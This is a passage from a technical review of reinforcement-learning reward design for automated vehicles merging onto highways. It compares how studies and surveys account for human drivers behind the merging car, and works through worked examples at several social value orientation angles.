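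With five actions each, six cars have 15,625 possible joint actions, too many to check in a fifth of a second. The supervisor therefore handles one car at a time, in order of urgency. Cars on the ramp rank above cars on the mainline, and their rank rises as they near the end of their lane. A short headway also raises a car's rank. The supervisor checks the top-ranked car first, much as the safety controller of Liu and colleagues does, and replaces an action that would lead to a collision within the next few steps. It then fixes that car's path, and the next car has to plan around it. Because ramp vehicles choose first and mainline vehicles adapt, this is a second way for a gap to open without a shared reward.

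In the hardest setting, Chen and colleagues' policy crashed in 16% of tests without the supervisor and in none when the supervisor looked seven to nine steps ahead. At twelve steps, the policy crashed in 5% of tests, because small errors in predicting human drivers add up. Average speed rose slightly, from 21.7 m/s to 22.7 m/s with eight steps. Other methods crashed in 18 to 52% of the same tests. Most of the method's advantage over them seems to come from the supervisor, since without it the policy did about as well as the best of them. Each setting had 90 tests, so zero crashes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

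The supervisor predicts human drivers with the IDM and a standard lane-changing rule, and the simulator moves them by the same formulas with 5% noise added. Its predictions would be much worse on a real road.

The researchers describe one run in detail to show what the policy had learned. About five seconds in, a mainline car slows to make room, the ramp car speeds up and merges, and the mainline car stays slow until it has a safe distance again. The same sequence then repeats with another car. The researchers report average speeds and collisions but not the delay for the cars behind, and they leave throughput and ramp queues to future work. They also note that their simulated human drivers do not account for the end of the merge lane and sometimes get stuck there. In training, the time these drivers spend stuck does not lower any vehicle's reward.

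### Credit for helping another car

*CARGO* uses almost the same road, reward and mixture of vehicles, and trains on the sum of the automated vehicles' rewards. To deal with the credit assignment problem, it gives cars a bonus for helping each other. A network predicts what car *j* will do next given what car *k* has just done, and *CARGO* compares this with the average prediction over all the actions car *k* could have taken. Car *k* receives a bonus if its action made car *j*'s next action more likely and that next action was better for the team than car *j*'s usual choice. For example, a mainline car receives a bonus when it slows down and so prompts a ramp car to merge. Without the bonus, the share of high-density runs in which every ramp vehicle merged fell from 31.0% to 2.3%, which is strong evidence that rewarding help matters in this simulator.

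The bonus covers only automated vehicles, both those that help and those that are helped. A separate safety cost, which has to stay below a limit, accounts for human drivers. It grows as time to collision shrinks, and it counts the nearest car behind as well as the one ahead, whether or not they are automated. Merge A, where the follower closes at 2 m/s from 32.5 m, would add at least 0.06 per step before weighting, and merge B would add nothing. A follower three seconds from a collision would add 0.33. The cost therefore penalizes a low-speed merge in front of a human driver, but like any measure based on time to collision, it does not penalize a tight merge at matched speed.

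The results distinguish crashes from failures to merge, which makes them more informative than those of most merging papers. A run counts as a success only if no vehicle crashes and every vehicle that started on the ramp merges, including the human-driven ones. At high density, with four or five vehicles of each kind, each method was tested 300 times.

| Method, high density | Every ramp vehicle merged | Crash | Neither |
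|---|---|---|---|
| *CARGO* | 31.0% | 4.7% | 64.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 18.0% | 10.7% | 71.3% |
| PPO with several vehicles | 12.3% | 11.0% | 76.7% |
| Model predictive control | 18.7% | 45.0% | 36.3% |

In nearly two-thirds of the best method's runs, no vehicles crashed but some failed to merge. PPO's crash rate was only slightly worse than those of the leading methods, but it left at least one vehicle on the ramp in three out of four runs. Some of these failures may be simulated human drivers getting stuck at the end of the lane, which no automated vehicle can fully prevent. The reported merging times cover only successful runs, so they describe at most the easiest third of the traffic.

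The same table shows that Chen and colleagues' method, which had no crashes in the original tests, crashed in 10.7% of runs when re-tested on nearly the same road at a similar density. The vehicles started at 20 to 30 m/s in the re-test, compared with 25 to 27 m/s in the original, and a different team trained the policy, so a small change in conditions may have been enough to cause the crashes.

### Rewards measured on the whole road

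A designer can also reward a vehicle for the conditions of all traffic on the road, whether automated or human-driven. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) does this with a roadside unit, a radio station beside the highway that collects data from the vehicles. The unit sends back the average speed and density on the approach, the merging area and the ramp, and the queue lengths. Each automated vehicle can change lane, accelerate or brake, or set the distance it keeps to the car ahead.

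The reward has six terms, two of which depend on the whole road. The efficiency term includes both the road's average speed and the vehicle's own speed, and another term depends on the queues before the merge and in the acceleration lane. The other four penalise danger, harsh acceleration, waiting at the end of the acceleration lane and changing lanes. The danger term lowers the reward when the vehicle is within 12 m of the leader or follower in its target lane.

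The road-wide terms appear to cover human-driven vehicles too, since every vehicle sends its data to the roadside unit. This makes the reward broader than a team sum of automated vehicles, but it has two weaknesses. First, an average hides what happens to individual vehicles. If one follower among forty vehicles loses 2 m/s, the average falls by only 0.05 m/s, which a policy can easily recover by driving faster itself. Second, the penalty grows little for the long queues that do the most damage upstream, because Ibork and colleagues take the logarithm of the queue length and squeeze it into a range between −1 and 1. By their formula, a queue that grows from 2 to 10 cars raises the penalty by 0.47 before weighting, while growth from 10 to 40 cars raises it by only 0.16.

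They simulated 3,600 vehicles an hour in each mainline lane, which is more than a real lane can carry, and 900 an hour from the ramp. For comparison, they ran a method in which automated cars adjust only their distance to the car ahead and never change lanes.

| Share of automated vehicles | Method | Average speed | Automated vehicles that crash | Ramp vehicles that merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Z-Merge | 10.7 m/s | 6.3% | 16.5% |
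| 5% | Gaps only | 9.6 m/s | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| 20% | Z-Merge | 16.4 m/s | 5.0% | 51.2% |
| 20% | Gaps only | 9.4 m/s | 0.1% | 28.2% |
| 60% | Z-Merge | 23.3 m/s | 2.7% | 93.3% |
| 60% | Gaps only | 9.1 m/s | 0.1% | 59.4% |

The gaps-only method has a lower collision rate in every row. But traffic moves at only about 9 m/s however many cars the method controls, and queues grow as its share of cars rises, because cars that open gaps slow the cars behind them. A reward that counted only the driver being let in would ignore this delay and favour too much yielding. Traffic moves much faster with Z-Merge, but even at its best, about one in 38 automated vehicles crashes. The speed, queue and merge figures include human-driven vehicles, whereas the collision rate counts only automated vehicles that hit something.

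*Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (Bin Mohaya and Seiler, 2026) trains all sixteen vehicles on one team reward. It uses QMIX, a method that learns a Q-value for each vehicle and combines them into a team value with a second network. The team value never falls when a vehicle's own Q-value rises, so the action each vehicle rates best for itself is also best for the team, as far as the learned values are right. The second network is needed only during training. Each vehicle observes only the car in front and the nearest relevant car on the other road, and an attention mechanism (a network layer that learns which inputs matter most) weighs what those two did over the past second.

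At each step, the team's reward includes 0.5 times the average speed on the highway plus 0.9 times the average speed on the ramp, both in m/s. Each collision subtracts 40 and ends the episode, and there is a penalty for time that vehicles spend below a minimum speed. Each vehicle also adds penalties for missing its desired speed, using fuel, and accelerating or braking.

The lane terms weigh lanes instead of vehicles. If ten highway cars each slow by 1 m/s so that one ramp car can gain 1 m/s, these terms rise by 0.4, although the highway cars together lose ten times as much speed as the ramp car gains. The individual speed penalties correct this. With a desired speed of 10 m/s, for example, they lower the reward by 3.0 for the ten cars and raise it by 0.3 for the one, so the total reward falls. The comfort penalty is far too small to discourage braking in the same way. A follower that brakes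 at 6 m/s² lowers the team reward by 0.06 per step, while one that drives 10% below its desired speed lowers it by 0.3.

The reward covers every vehicle on this road, including the follower and the cars behind it, but only because all sixteen are learners and none has a human driver. Compared with IDM drivers in SUMO, the trained vehicles drove faster, crashed less often and used slightly more fuel. Bin Mohaya and Seiler give these results as curves, without separate figures for the cars behind a merge, and leave mixed traffic to later work.

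### Nine vehicles in one function

Real drivers do not share a reward, so a policy trained among fully cooperative vehicles might rely on more cooperation than real drivers offer. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) therefore gives each vehicle its own goals. The nine vehicles are the ego vehicle on the ramp and, in the lane it is trying to join, the four cars ahead of it and the four behind. Each aims to drive at 15 m/s with little acceleration, and each pair shares a penalty for being on a collision course.

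Training self-interested vehicles together can go round in circles, because whenever one improves its policy, the others have a reason to change theirs. A potential game avoids this. It has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a vehicle's own reward whenever that vehicle alone changes its policy. Climbing the potential then leads to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no vehicle can do better by changing its policy alone. Leaving out the weights, Yan and Liu's potential at each step is

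$$\phi = \sum_{i} r_i^{\text{self}} + \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}$$

where $r_i^{\text{self}}$ holds the speed and comfort terms of vehicle *i* and $r_{ij}$ the penalty that vehicles *i* and *j* share.

This potential function closely resembles a team reward. It contains the squared acceleration of all eight mainline cars, so a merge that makes both the follower and the car behind it brake is penalised for both. Yan and Liu's proof that the function also represents each vehicle's self-interest relies on a strong assumption, that the other vehicles' paths don't change when one vehicle changes its policy. This holds for each car's physics once its actions are fixed, but the trained cars observe their neighbours and react to them, and merging depends on those reactions. Vehicles trained to maximise the potential have to count the follower's discomfort, which a selfish ego vehicle would ignore, so they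 probably take more account of surrounding traffic than the theory of self-interest implies.

The tests do not measure this, since every reported metric describes the ego vehicle. In 500 simulated merges per condition, the jointly trained policy had no collisions when the other cars used the trained policy or the IDM. When they held a constant speed and ignored it, it crashed in about 3% of merges, the same as a policy trained alone with the same reward. Among IDM drivers, the jointly trained policy was much smoother than the one trained alone, with an average jerk of 2.3 m/s³ against 9.8 m/s³, but it was also slower, averaging 5.7 m/s against 9.7 m/s. The smoother driving may be worse for the cars behind, since slow merges reduce the road's capacity the most. The pattern was weaker on 100 merges from the recorded Interstate 80 traffic, where the policy kept a minimum distance of 11.5 m from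 other cars, against 9.5 m for the human drivers, and drove about 10% more slowly.

| System | Whose outcomes enter the training signal | Human drivers in that signal | Results that include human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | automated vehicles in the neighbourhood | no | none clearly |
| *CARGO* | all automated vehicles | only as a safety cost for gaps that are closing | completed merges, average speed, crashes |
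| Ibork and colleagues | the vehicle itself, plus speed and queues on the whole road | yes, as averages | average speed, queues, completed merges |
| Bin Mohaya and Seiler | all vehicles | none on the road | none on the road |
| Yan and Liu | ego vehicle and eight mainline cars | learning vehicles stand in for them | none |

The altruistic MARL method of Toghi and colleagues is an exception to this pattern, because its reward includes the outcomes of individual human drivers, with an adjustable weight.

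### Training that ends with every car braking

Vehicles trained together can also settle on behaviour that suits none of them. In *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schester and Ortiz (2024) trained merging and mainline cars against each other on a taper ramp, using DDPG to set each trained car's acceleration between −5 and 4 m/s². One network controls the merging cars and another controls the mainline cars that react. The remaining mainline cars drive at a constant speed or accelerate at random. The full scene has two cars on the ramp and at least two on the mainline.

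Performance fluctuated during training and peaked at around 4.3 million episodes. After about 7 million episodes, both networks settled on braking constantly at 5 m/s², regardless of the surrounding traffic. This stops a car travelling at 25 m/s in five seconds. The reward curve had flattened, which can look like successful training, but Schester and Ortiz describe the result as a local minimum, a poor solution that small adjustments cannot improve.

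The reward weights may explain why braking was so attractive. A completed merge earns 1,000 points, an at-fault collision loses 100,000, and each step of braking loses as many points as the deceleration in m/s². The discount factor is 0.9 per tenth of a second, so an outcome 50 steps away, the length of a typical episode, counts at 0.5% of its value. At the start, the merge is therefore worth about 5 points and the crash about −515, while braking at the limit all the way loses about 50. Constant braking scores better than carrying on whenever the chance of a crash exceeds roughly 10%, and the 5 points for merging make almost no difference.

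Schester and Ortiz published collision tables for the best network, saved long before the collapse. With 15 m between mainline cars, it came close to the best result any controller could achieve. On ramps of 60 m or longer, it crashed from only one of the tested starting positions. They gave no collision count for the later networks, so the study does not show how rarely cars that always brake would crash. It does show that more training can make a merging policy worse, and that designers have to look at what the cars do to notice this. Among the published results, the gaps-only method and the high-density runs of *CARGO* are better examples of a low crash rate alongside a bad outcome.

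### Steering the flow instead of the merging car

Some learned controllers are trained to improve traffic as a whole and don't drive the merging car. The ramp meter is the oldest tool for this. In San Diego, engineers manually cut the ramp's inflow and briefly recovered the capacity that the merge had lost. A learned meter would instead use data from road detectors to set the rate at which the signal lets cars through. Its reward can be the flow past the merge or everyone's total travel time. A meter rewarded only for mainline speed can score well by keeping the ramp closed. Variable speed limits slow the mainline upstream of the merge, so that fewer cars arrive at the back of the queue. Their reward has to balance the time lost under the lower limit against the time saved by avoiding a breakdown in traffic flow.

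Automated cars can do similar work from within the traffic. Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen (2018), in *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning*, trained mainline cars to smooth the waves that merging vehicles cause. When a car ahead slows, the trained car lets the gap shrink instead of copying the braking, so the drivers behind it slow less. With 10% of the cars automated, the waves almost disappeared in simulation, and even 2.5% made them rarer and smaller. This is a far smaller share than the MARL merging systems need, probably because one car that doesn't pass on a wave protects everybody behind it in the lane.

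In such a system the merging cars can drive as carelessly as before. The controller restores the flow but doesn't help the first follower, who has to brake before the wave reaches an automated car.

Average speed can be a poor road-wide reward when vehicles join and leave the road. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) showed that a policy can manipulate it. If automated cars hold traffic back at the entrance, the few cars on the measured stretch drive fast, and the average rises while fewer cars get through. For example, a road with 20 cars per kilometre travelling at 100 km/h carries 2,000 cars an hour, while one with 30 cars per kilometre at 80 km/h carries 2,400. Cui and colleagues instead used a measure that reflects how efficiently vehicles get through the network.

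The objection applies to several of the merging systems, which both reward and report average speed. The queue term of Ibork and colleagues partly guards against it, because cars held back before the merge count as a queue if they slow below 2 m/s. But the simulated road is 320 m long, so some of the cars held back might still be waiting outside the measured area.

### Connections, numbers and simulators

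Vehicles trained with a shared reward do not necessarily need to communicate on the road, because the simulator computes the reward only during training. The policies in *CARGO* and in Yan and Liu's work act on what each vehicle can sense for itself. Some of these systems need a connection for other reasons. Chen and colleagues' supervisor would run in a station beside the ramp, which would receive every automated vehicle's intended action and send back a safe one within a fifth of a second. The computation took about 28 milliseconds in the hardest setting, not counting message transmission. Ibork and colleagues' policy uses the roadside unit for every decision. The unit communicates by radio over 500 m, and the policy's road-wide averages would be incomplete if older cars could not report their speeds.

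The share of automated vehicles is a harder limit. About half of the vehicles are automated in Chen and colleagues' hardest setting and in *CARGO*, and all of them are in Bin Mohaya and Seiler's simulation. Of these studies, only Ibork and colleagues' varied the share widely. When 5% of vehicles were automated, their policy got 16.5% of ramp vehicles onto the highway, practically the same as the gaps-only method, but with crashes that the gaps-only method avoided. At that share, a ramp car seldom meets an automated car in the right place. For years, most vehicles that an automated car meets at a ramp would be driven by people, and most of these rewards don't include them.

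Researchers trained all of these policies in simulation and, apart from the replayed merges on Interstate 80, tested them there too. Simulated human drivers follow the IDM or something like it, and the vehicles that learn to yield have trained with vehicles that run the same network. They can therefore learn behaviour that works only with each other. A mainline car may slow down to open a gap because a ramp car running the same network would accelerate into it at once. If a human driver hesitates instead, the mainline car blocks the lane for nothing. In Yan and Liu's tests, which give a first idea of the size of this problem, the ego vehicle averaged 11.0 m/s among cars that used its own policy and 5.7 m/s among IDM drivers.

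## What surveys of the literature count

Poots's charge is about a whole literature, so individually chosen formulas cannot settle it. Surveys seem to offer a fairer test because they grade many papers under the same headings. In the count most relevant to merging, Tian and colleagues graded 16 studies under the heading of on-ramp merging and credited half of them with "unselfishness", which seems to count against Poots's charge.

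A study can earn credit for five criteria. Driving efficiency means keeping up a high average speed, training efficiency means learning quickly, and interpretability means that people can follow how the algorithm decides. Driving safety mainly means avoiding collisions. Unselfishness is the vehicle's ability to "consider and accommodate the intentions" of human drivers. To earn credit for a criterion, a study has to build it into the algorithm and verify it. For example, a paper that discusses safety without showing fewer collisions or consistently safe distances gets no credit for safety.

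| Criterion | Ramp studies credited, of 16 | Share across all four kinds of road |
|---|---|---|
| Driving efficiency | 14 | 77.8% |
| Driving safety | 9 | 58% |
| Interpretability | 9 | 39.5% |
| Training efficiency | 8 | 54.3% |
| Unselfishness | 8 | 35.8% |

Ramp studies score higher on unselfishness than studies of the other kinds of road, which are highways, roundabouts and unsignalised intersections. If half of the ramp studies really took account of other drivers, Poots's general claim would be clearly exaggerated. The rows for unselfishness add up to 28 of 80 studies, or 35%, so the published total is slightly off.

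### What earned the credit

Judging by their titles and by Tian and colleagues' descriptions, only eight of the 16 studies train vehicles to merge. Seven others train controllers for ramp meters or speed limits, and one is about leaving the highway by an off-ramp. Five of the eight merging studies are credited with considering surrounding traffic. Counting only those eight raises the credited share from 50% to 63%, but the literature looks different once the reasons for each credit are taken into account.

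| Ground for the credit | Studies | What learns | Do human drivers' outcomes enter a merging vehicle's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARL | 3 | vehicles in two, ramp meters in one | apparently not |
| Ramp metering or speed limits | 2 | traffic signals and signs | no merging vehicle learns |
| Modelling other drivers' intentions | 2 | vehicles | not on this ground |
| A game that includes their payoffs | 1 | vehicle | possibly |

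In the MARL group, Chen and colleagues' reward formula includes only automated vehicles. Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) coordinate connected and automated vehicles, so the "general driving performance" they optimise is probably that of those vehicles alone. The third study, by F. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2019), is about ramp metering. Tian and colleagues seem to treat MARL as inherently unselfish because several learners maximise a joint reward, but such a reward can leave out human drivers.

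The intentions group raises the same distinction as the work of Bouton and colleagues, between predicting what other drivers will do and considering the effects on them. Bouton and colleagues' policy estimated how patient each driver was, but used the estimate only to merge sooner and avoid a crash. Kherroubi, Aknine and Bacha (2022) feed a model of drivers' intentions into DDPG, and the reward terms that Tian and colleagues mention are penalties for collisions and for stopping. M. Li, Z. Li and colleagues (2023) consider whether other vehicles intend to cooperate. Their work might also take account of effects on surrounding traffic because it uses the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), which Tian and colleagues list under safety. If the reward computes this rate for the driver behind, it includes an effect on that driver.

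The remaining candidate is the game by He, Lou and colleagues (2023). Tian and colleagues say that it considers the profits of human-driven vehicles, as the strict definition requires. But the paper's title describes "constrained adversarial" reinforcement learning, in which an opponent learns to make the task harder for the policy. If the game is between the policy and such an opponent, the opponent's payoffs are not those of an ordinary driver who wants a smooth trip.

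If "unselfish" means that a merging vehicle's reward includes outcomes for human drivers, at most one of the eight credits is correct for the reason given, and a second may be correct because of the DRAC term.

The strict definition also adds the paper by Lin and colleagues, which Tian and colleagues credit with safety only, although its reward includes a penalty for the follower's braking. Tian and colleagues seem to apply their rule on verification unevenly. It could justify leaving out Lin and colleagues, who never reported how hard the followers braked in their tests, but Tian and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with unselfishness even though that study has no clear published result for human drivers either. Tian and colleagues do not say what measurement would verify unselfishness, and they mention only design features when describing the eight studies.

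The headings cause some of the trouble. B. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2021) reward a ramp meter for the average speed in the merging area and penalise it for the queue on the ramp. M. Yang, Z. Li and colleagues (2019) reward theirs for cutting the total travel time of all vehicles. Both rewards cover every driver on the road, but the studies get credit only for efficiency. Two other ramp-metering studies get credit for unselfishness because they use ramp metering. The "efficiency" heading also includes rewards based only on the ego vehicle's speed.

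Five of the 13 credits for unselfishness on highways rest on a penalty or limit on the ego vehicle's lane changes. Changing lanes less often should disturb other drivers less, which is a reasonable assumption on an open road. But it is weak evidence of unselfishness in a merging vehicle, which has to change lanes once. The system of Liu, Dang and colleagues would earn this credit because its reward penalises lane changes, even though it protects only the gap in front of the ego vehicle.

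### Fourteen merging rows in another review

*A Review on Reinforcement Learning-based Highway Autonomous Vehicle Control* summarises each study in a table row, with a column for what the reward contains. Fourteen rows are about on-ramps or merging. In four of them, the reward column clearly refers to other drivers or to traffic as a whole: "safe altruistic behavior", "socially desirable behaviors", "traffic throughput" and "flow". Two more are ambiguous. One lists "braking", which means the follower's braking, because the row describes the study by Lin and colleagues. The other lists "average speed", which could mean the speed of the ego vehicle or of all vehicles. The remaining eight list items such as collisions, comfort, speed and a completed merge.

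The review's text adds one more paper to the count. The entry for S. Wang, Fujii and Yoshimura (2022) lists only "efficiency, goal, driving comfort, and safety", but according to the text their reward favours high speeds for both automated and human-driven vehicles. The count is therefore four from the column alone, six with the text and Lin and colleagues' formula, and seven if "average speed" means all traffic. Between 29% and 50% of the rows show some regard for other vehicles, so this review does not support the claim that existing methods consider only the ego vehicle.

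Three of the four clear cases, however, are about cars already on the highway. In two papers by Toghi and colleagues and one by Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, automated cars learn to make room for a human driver who is merging or leaving. That is considerate driving, but it doesn't show whether an automated car merging from the ramp is considerate of the driver behind it.

The reviewers' introduction names "minimizing disruptions to traffic flow" as a common objective of reward design, but the four headings in their section on rewards are safety, efficiency, comfort and adaptability. Under efficiency, they mention that some papers look at overall traffic flow or the progress of all vehicles. Comfort means the comfort of the ego vehicle's passengers. The formula with an explicit term for human drivers, from Valiente and colleagues, appears in full under adaptability, which covers only that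 paper. The section's closing summary says that most papers reward safety and efficiency and fewer reward comfort and adaptability, and doesn't mention other drivers.

A table also sorts the rewards by type, with one entry for "social utility". That entry includes Bouton and colleagues' merging policy, on the grounds that a time penalty encourages the vehicle to reach its goal quickly. Reaching the goal quickly benefits the person in the merging car. The entry omits the first of Toghi and colleagues' two papers, the one with "socially desirable behaviors" in its row.

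Tian and colleagues' list and this one can be combined. Without the traffic signals, the off-ramp and the mainline cars that make room, and with duplicates removed, 16 studies remain in which a merging vehicle learns. Two of them, by Lin and colleagues and by S. Wang and colleagues, fairly clearly reward that vehicle for what happens to human drivers. Four more are open:

- He and colleagues, because of the game
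- M. Li and colleagues, because of DRAC
- the study with "average speed" in its row
- Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), whose row includes "flow"

So the share is between an eighth and three-eighths. I would not put much weight on the exact limits, since they rest mostly on other people's one-line descriptions, but even at the upper limit, Poots would be right about most of this group.

### Objectives missing from driving rewards in general

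*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the reward terms of published driving systems into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The systems covered city driving, lane changes, racing and merging. No category covers delay or discomfort to other road users, so this omission is not peculiar to merging research. The reviewers describe the terms that fitted no category as mostly aids to learning, such as rewards for exploration. Their section on a neglected objective is about economic costs such as fuel.

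Other drivers are covered under safety, as objects to avoid. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous term such as time to collision or headway, and they consider time to collision the better indicator of risk. Such a reward would probably not discourage merge A, where the time to collision is about 16 seconds. The highway review cites a lane-merging system that treats only times under four seconds as unsafe.

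The two reviews also describe a paper by Hu and colleagues differently. One describes its reward as having a term for traffic flow and classifies it under "social utility". The other lists a collision penalty, a reward for reaching the goal, and a penalty for hard braking, which it counts as passenger comfort. One description must be incomplete, so the study is among the open cases.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function. One is to look for missing attributes, which are outcomes the reward leaves out. A policy trained only on progress may accelerate and brake violently because its reward has no term for passenger comfort. Likewise, a merging policy may make the car behind brake hard if its reward has no term for that car's braking.

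Their list of what a driving reward should cover includes progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. It also includes effects outside the vehicle, starting with the effect on people in other cars. They then set out ten published reward functions in full, often after writing to the researchers. None of the ten scores another driver's delay or braking. The closest is a bonus for keeping a larger distance from the nearest vehicle, and one function gives a bonus of 0.5 for overtaking. These systems drive in cities, through junctions, on highways and on a race track. None was built for on-ramps, so the omission Poots complains of seems to be common in the wider field.

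Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute as a reason to look more closely at a reward, not as proof that the reward is bad. This is the right standard for merging too, because a reward for matching the speed of traffic also helps the vehicle behind.

Another of their checks separates two kinds of term that a survey would count alike. They advise designers to reward outcomes and to be wary of rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as keeping a distance from other vehicles, because a policy can pursue the behaviour at the expense of the outcome. By this test, Lin and colleagues' penalty for the follower's braking applies to an outcome for another person. Their reward for staying in the middle of the gap and the whole cost function of Nishi and colleagues encourage a way of driving, and neither takes account of the length of the gap.

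### Which papers, and how much weight

The counts depend heavily on who chose the papers. Tian and colleagues list 16 ramp studies and the highway review lists 14, but only three appear in both lists, by Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Wang and Chan (2017). Neither survey explains how its studies were chosen. RACE-SM, published in March 2024, is not among the 16 that Tian and colleagues graded ten months later. However, Knox and colleagues say they took every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues devoted to driving, and arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study.

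Poots gives no rule either, and the sample is smaller. The review in RACE-SM covers seven learned merging systems. Poots describes three as considering only the ego vehicle's goals (Triest et al., Nie et al. and Wu et al.) and two as considering surrounding vehicles incompletely (Lin et al. and Liu et al.), and does not explicitly judge the other two. Poots introduces the five with "for example", so they are meant to illustrate the criticism, not to count how often it applies. But the sentence in the introduction is about existing methods in general, and five papers are too few to support it.

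The choice of papers also favours the charge. None of the seven trains several vehicles together, which is the approach that led Tian and colleagues to call two merging studies unselfish. RACE-SM does discuss Toghi and colleagues' sympathetic cars, but separately, when it covers the psychological concept behind Poots's own reward. If it had listed them among the merging methods, the review would have had to mention an existing reward that includes human drivers individually. One could fairly reply that those cars are on the mainline, while Poots is concerned with the merging car. A claim limited to merging cars would be much easier to defend, but Poots's claim is slightly broader.

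A survey that counts which reward terms papers use would leave out the size of each term, even with a perfect sample and careful coding. Lin and colleagues' braking penalty takes only 0.07 off the reward for merge A. A penalty ten times larger would change what the policy does, but the survey would count it the same way.

Ticking off whether a reward function penalises collisions can be very misleading, as Knox and colleagues show. For nine of their ten reward functions, they could compare a trip in which the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine give the crash a higher score. Six of those seven include a collision penalty, so a survey that only checked for one would credit them with safety. In the formula used with the driving simulator CARLA, as Knox and colleagues report it, total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002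 points, while each metre of progress adds 1. (A crash also ends the trip, so the car loses the points for any remaining progress.) They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored not driving at all higher than driving. Even the strictest of the nine would allow crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

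Papers often omit the weights of their reward terms. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten papers they reviewed fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a trip, and they had to get the missing details from the researchers. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most papers simply add the terms together, and that others use weights set by hand with little to guide the choice.

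All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards used trial and error, adjusting the formula until the trained policy behaved as they wanted. A designer who judges a merging policy by its collisions, its jerk and the time it takes will stop adjusting once those are good, so the reward term for the following vehicle can end up with almost any weight.

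## Experiments that vary the weight given to other drivers

Finding out what a term in a reward function does takes an experiment. The cleanest approach is to train the same algorithm on the same road several times, changing only the weight that the reward gives to other drivers. Poots ran such a test on a merging car, using a measure from psychology to set the weight. Other researchers have run comparable tests on mainline cars that let a ramp vehicle in, and on cars that choose routes through a city.

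### An angle between self and others

Social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person weighs their own gain against someone else's. Psychologists measure it by having people choose how to divide rewards between themselves and another person. Griesinger and Livingston proposed in 1973 to express the result as an angle φ. An agent with that angle tries to maximise

$$g = r_{\text{self}}\cos\varphi + r_{\text{other}}\sin\varphi$$

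In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) call an agent egoistic at φ = 0, where only its own reward counts, prosocial at π/4 (45°), where both rewards have a weight of 0.71, and altruistic at π/2 (90°), where only the other person's reward counts. A negative angle is competitive, because the agent gains when the other loses. In the psychological studies they cite, about half of people were classed as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic, which is close to egoistic.

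Schwarting and colleagues use the angle mainly to predict other drivers. Their program calculates how a nearby car would move if its driver had various angles, then picks the angle that best fits what the car does. On 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, this cut the error in predicted positions by 25% compared with a model that predicts each car on its own. Assuming that every driver was egoistic cut it by only 5%. They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them, and suggest that an automated car could become more competitive when it merges too. A car that merges with an angle of π/4 is therefore more considerate than most merging drivers.

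Poots instead includes a fixed angle in the ego vehicle's reward, much as Crosato and colleagues did for cars that meet pedestrians.

### Road, traffic and training

The ramp in RACE-SM has a 75 m taper followed by a 200 m lane beside a two-lane highway, with 150 m of highway before and after. The ego vehicle can merge anywhere along the 200 m except the last 5 m. Highway cars enter at 26 m/s. In training, a new car enters the right lane each second with probability 0.3 and the left lane with probability 0.1, or about 1,080 and 360 vehicles an hour. There is one automated vehicle on the road at a time. When its centre crosses into the highway lane, SUMO takes control of it and the next vehicle starts on the ramp.

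At an angle of π/4, the average reward levelled off after about 10 million of the 15 million training steps. Collisions in the regular tests during training fell to zero at 7.7 million steps and stayed there. Poots writes that training converged at every angle but shows the curves only for π/4.

The reward combines two utilities, one for the ego vehicle and one for its neighbours:

$$U_{\text{ego}} = \tfrac{1}{13}\,v + \tfrac{4}{13}\min(v_L - v,\ 0)$$

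$$U_{\text{others}} = \tfrac{15}{389}\,G - \tfrac{6}{13}\,c + \tfrac{8}{13}\min(v - v_F,\ 0)$$

Here *v*, $v_L$ and $v_F$ are the speeds of the ego vehicle, the leader and the follower, *G* is the length of the gap, and *c* is the ego vehicle's distance from the centre of the gap. The ego vehicle thus gains from speed but loses if it drives faster than its leader, because it would then have to brake after merging. The neighbours gain from a long gap, and lose if the vehicle merges off-centre or more slowly than the follower. If the gaps ahead and behind are both longer than 40 m, *c* counts as zero. The full reward is

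$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{before the merging area} \\ -20 & \text{after a crash} \\ U_{\text{ego}}\cos\varphi + U_{\text{others}}\sin\varphi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The calculations below assume that the reward in the last line is given once, at the moment of the merge. As printed, it applies at every step once the vehicle reaches the merging area, but the trained policy at π/4 collected only about 3 points per episode, which fits a single reward.

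### Merges A and B at three angles

In merge A, the ego vehicle enters an 80 m gap at 24 m/s, 5 m behind the centre. In merge B, it enters the centre of a 100 m gap three seconds later at 26 m/s, and the delay reduces the reward to 74% of what it would otherwise be.

| | Merge A | Merge B |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's utility | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Others: length of the gap | 3.08 | 3.86 |
| Others: distance from the centre | −2.31 | 0 |
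| Others: slower than the follower | −1.23 | 0 |
| Reward at SVO 0, with delay | 1.85 | 1.48 |
| Reward at SVO π/4, with delay | 0.98 | 3.06 |
| Reward at SVO π/2, with delay | −0.45 | 2.85 |

The selfish setting favours merge A, and the other two clearly favour merge B. Lin and colleagues' reward, which penalises the follower's braking, gave the two merges almost the same score, so RACE-SM discourages the disruptive merge much more strongly.

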